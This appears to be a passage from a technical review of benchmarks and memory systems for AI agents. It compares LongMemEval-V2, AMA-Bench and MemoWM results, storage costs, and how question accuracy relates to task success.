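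The fact about "Explore" could help the next agent that needs to find popular projects, and LongMemEval-V2's questions are meant to cover this kind of lasting knowledge. Knowing what the agent typed at step 14 is useful mainly for diagnosing that run or continuing it without repeating the mistake.

All answers are free-form, and Qwen3-32B judges each one right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. On 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, its verdicts matched human labels 92.67% of the time. It accepted seven answers that people rejected and rejected 15 that they accepted, so it put GPT-5.2's accuracy on this sample at 65.7%, compared with 68.3% by the human labels. The check covered only one model's answers, so the errors could be larger, or could overstate accuracy, for a system that phrases its answers differently.

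GPT-5.2 scored 72.26% across all six domains, the highest of the eight models that Zhao and colleagues tested without a memory system. It received each run directly, up to its limit of 400,000 tokens. Every web run fit within that limit, since the longest has about 166,000 tokens. A LongMemEval-V2 collection of 100 runs is more than 60 times the limit, so GPT-5.2 couldn't read it all at once.

### Memory systems that lose to the whole record

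Most memory systems did worse than giving the model the whole record of the run. Qwen3-32B answered 51.8% of questions correctly across the six domains when given the whole record. The best existing memory system reached 46.1%, and several scored below 30%.

The whole-record method scored highest even though some records were cut. Qwen3-32B accepts only about 32,000 tokens, so Zhao and colleagues removed the middle of longer runs. In a sample of their questions, 63% of the supporting evidence lay in the middle three-fifths of the run, so the cuts must have removed some of the evidence.

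Many of the memory systems rewrite the record before storing it, and they often discard the details needed to answer the questions. Mem0, for example, extracts facts from text. It stored a man's name, job, dog and favourite food from his short introduction, but it stored nothing from 15 steps of a household simulation.

A test in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms and objects, measured how much accuracy is lost when memory systems rewrite recorded steps and how much is lost when they retrieve them. Qwen3-32B answered 46% of questions correctly when it received exactly the steps it needed. It answered 27% to 37% correctly when one of four memory systems had rewritten those steps, and 20% to 26% when the system also had to find them.

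Zhao and colleagues' system, AMA-Agent, links each change to the action that caused it and can write code to search the original log. With Qwen3-32B, it scored 57.2%, 11 points above the best existing memory system but only five above the same model reading the whole record. GPT-5-mini scored 67.8% by reading the run without a memory system. For a single web run that fits in the input, choosing a stronger model may help more than adding a memory system.

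### MemoWM: storing what a model cannot predict

Zhao and colleagues present the web results only in a chart, but *MemoWM* gives numbers for 13 memory systems on the same questions. It also tests them on LongMemEval-V2's 100-run collections. The table shows six of the systems, with storage in thousands of bits (kbit) per recorded page.

| Memory system | AMA-Bench, web | LongMemEval-V2 | Storage on LongMemEval-V2 |
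|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 44.9% | 40.3% | 71.9 kbit |
| MemGPT | 35.4% | 45.0% | 74.9 kbit |
| A-Mem | 34.9% | 41.3% | 78.3 kbit |
| MIRIX | 37.2% | 39.6% | 10.8 kbit |
| MEM1 | 15.0% | 29.4% | 18.1 kbit |
| MemoWM | 43.6% | 42.9% | 9.4 kbit |

Plain retrieval scored highest on AMA-Bench's web questions, while MemGPT, which lets a model manage and search its own memory store, scored highest on LongMemEval-V2. The systems rank differently enough on the two benchmarks that a good score on one only weakly predicts a good score on the other. The LongMemEval-V2 scores aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' because Qwen3.5-9B judged the free-form answers here instead of GPT-5.2.

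MemoWM is designed to save space. It converts each page into 1,024 short codes, and a world model (a model trained to predict what follows an action) predicts the codes of the next page. MemoWM stores a code only when a wrong prediction would probably harm later answers enough to justify the space the code takes up. When someone asks a question, the world model fills in the missing codes.

The idea works, but the world model accounts for little of the saving on LongMemEval-V2. Storing all the codes without it takes 14.3 kbit per page, only 4.9 kbit more than with it, and accuracy is almost identical (42.98% without the world model, 42.91% with it). The world model has about 29 million 16-bit parameters, or 465 million bits, so it would save more storage than it takes up only after about 95,000 pages. All 1,540 runs collected for LongMemEval-V2 contain about 43,000 pages. MemGPT stores much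 more per page, so MemoWM, including its world model, would take less storage than MemGPT after about 7,000 pages.

The training runs and the test used different tasks on the same WebArena websites, so the world model had already learned what those sites look like. If the sites were redesigned, its predictions would probably be worse, and MemoWM would have to store more codes or it might fill in the wrong content.

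### Which stored pages help with which questions

Yang and colleagues measured how much a single stored page visit helps a model answer questions. They chose 60 visits from LongMemEval-V2's 100-run collections and paired each with several questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered each question twice, once with the chosen visit and four unrelated ones in the prompt, and once with only the four unrelated visits.

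When the visit contained the answer, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 46.0%. For similar questions whose answers the screening did not find in the visit, accuracy rose by an average of three points. The difference between the two gains averaged 33 points over the 60 visits, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 46. With a different model, the difference was 60 points.

Including a page that contained the answer helped, but the model still failed on 54% of these questions with the answer in its prompt. That fits the control tests, in which models given the right runs still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

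Replacing the original page text with summaries lost most of the benefit of visits that contained the answer. The advantage of these visits over the comparison questions was 32 points with the original text, six with a summary and slightly negative with a structured record of the lesson learned. The summaries averaged 323 tokens, against 9,228 for the original text. The model wrote the summaries without access to the later questions, and it often omitted the value or label that a question needed. A model instructed to keep names and numbers might do better.

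These results seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that notes help, but Wu and colleagues kept the original pages alongside the notes, while Yang and colleagues replaced the pages with summaries. Yang and colleagues also left out the false-premise questions and nearly all the pitfalls, where a general lesson might be more useful than a page's exact text.

Finding the right visit was difficult too. For the 75 questions with distinctive enough answers, the best search method placed 40% of the visits containing the answer in its top ten, compared with about 1% by chance. Of the 165 visits that contained an answer to any of these questions, 119 contained the answer to only one, so a system that discards pages can't easily predict which ones it will need.

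### From answering questions to completing tasks

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LongMemEval-V2 measures only whether a memory system returns useful evidence, while success also depends on planning and carrying out actions. Its scores therefore don't show that an agent with a better memory completes more tasks.

Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of a link between accuracy on questions and success on tasks. They tested the same Qwen3-32B agent with each of six kinds of memory and compared the two measures. The tasks came from TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, and Spider2, a benchmark of database queries.

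| Memory | TextWorld: questions | TextWorld: tasks | Spider2: questions | Spider2: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA-Agent | 40.4% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 26.2% |
| Whole record | 33.0% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 23.5% |
| Plain retrieval | 13.9% | 37.5% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| MemoryBank | 11.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Mem0 | 11.8% | 30.0% | 12.9% | 15.6% |
| HippoRAG | 11.6% | 27.5% | 50.5% | 23.8% |

The correlation between question scores and task scores is 0.96 on TextWorld and 0.98 on Spider2, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. These figures are uncertain because they come from only six systems. Systems with similar question scores can also differ more on tasks. On TextWorld, the bottom four systems are within 2.3 points of one another on questions but ten points apart on tasks.

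There are larger obstacles to applying this result to web agents. Neither test involves websites, and Zhao and colleagues say their work covers only memory within a single task, such as remembering which door an agent has already unlocked. LongMemEval-V2 is about using old runs to do new tasks, which Zhao and colleagues leave for later research.

Yang and colleagues tested whether stored experience helps with new problems in two coding benchmarks and found no measurable effect, even with the original text. This is weak evidence about web agents, because programming problems may have less in common with one another than tasks on the same website, and because one of the two tests produced only 40 usable comparisons. Still, it is a reason not to assume that memories useful for answering factual questions will help a model with other work.

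An agent on a working site also needs some of this knowledge less than a model answering questions does, because it can open a form and see which fields have asterisks. But knowing where ServiceNow keeps warranty dates, or that "Resolution notes" becomes compulsory, could save it many steps or prevent a failure. Scores on workflow and pitfall questions might therefore predict an agent's success better than scores on questions about page contents, but nobody has tested this.

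WorkArena would suit this test because its templates can generate new tasks with different names and values. Researchers could give one agent each of the memory systems in turn, filled with LongMemEval-V2's runs, and count how many new tasks it completes with each. They would also have to measure time, because an agent that consulted AgentRunbook-C before every step of a 28-step run, at 108 seconds each time, would spend about 50 minutes waiting for responses.
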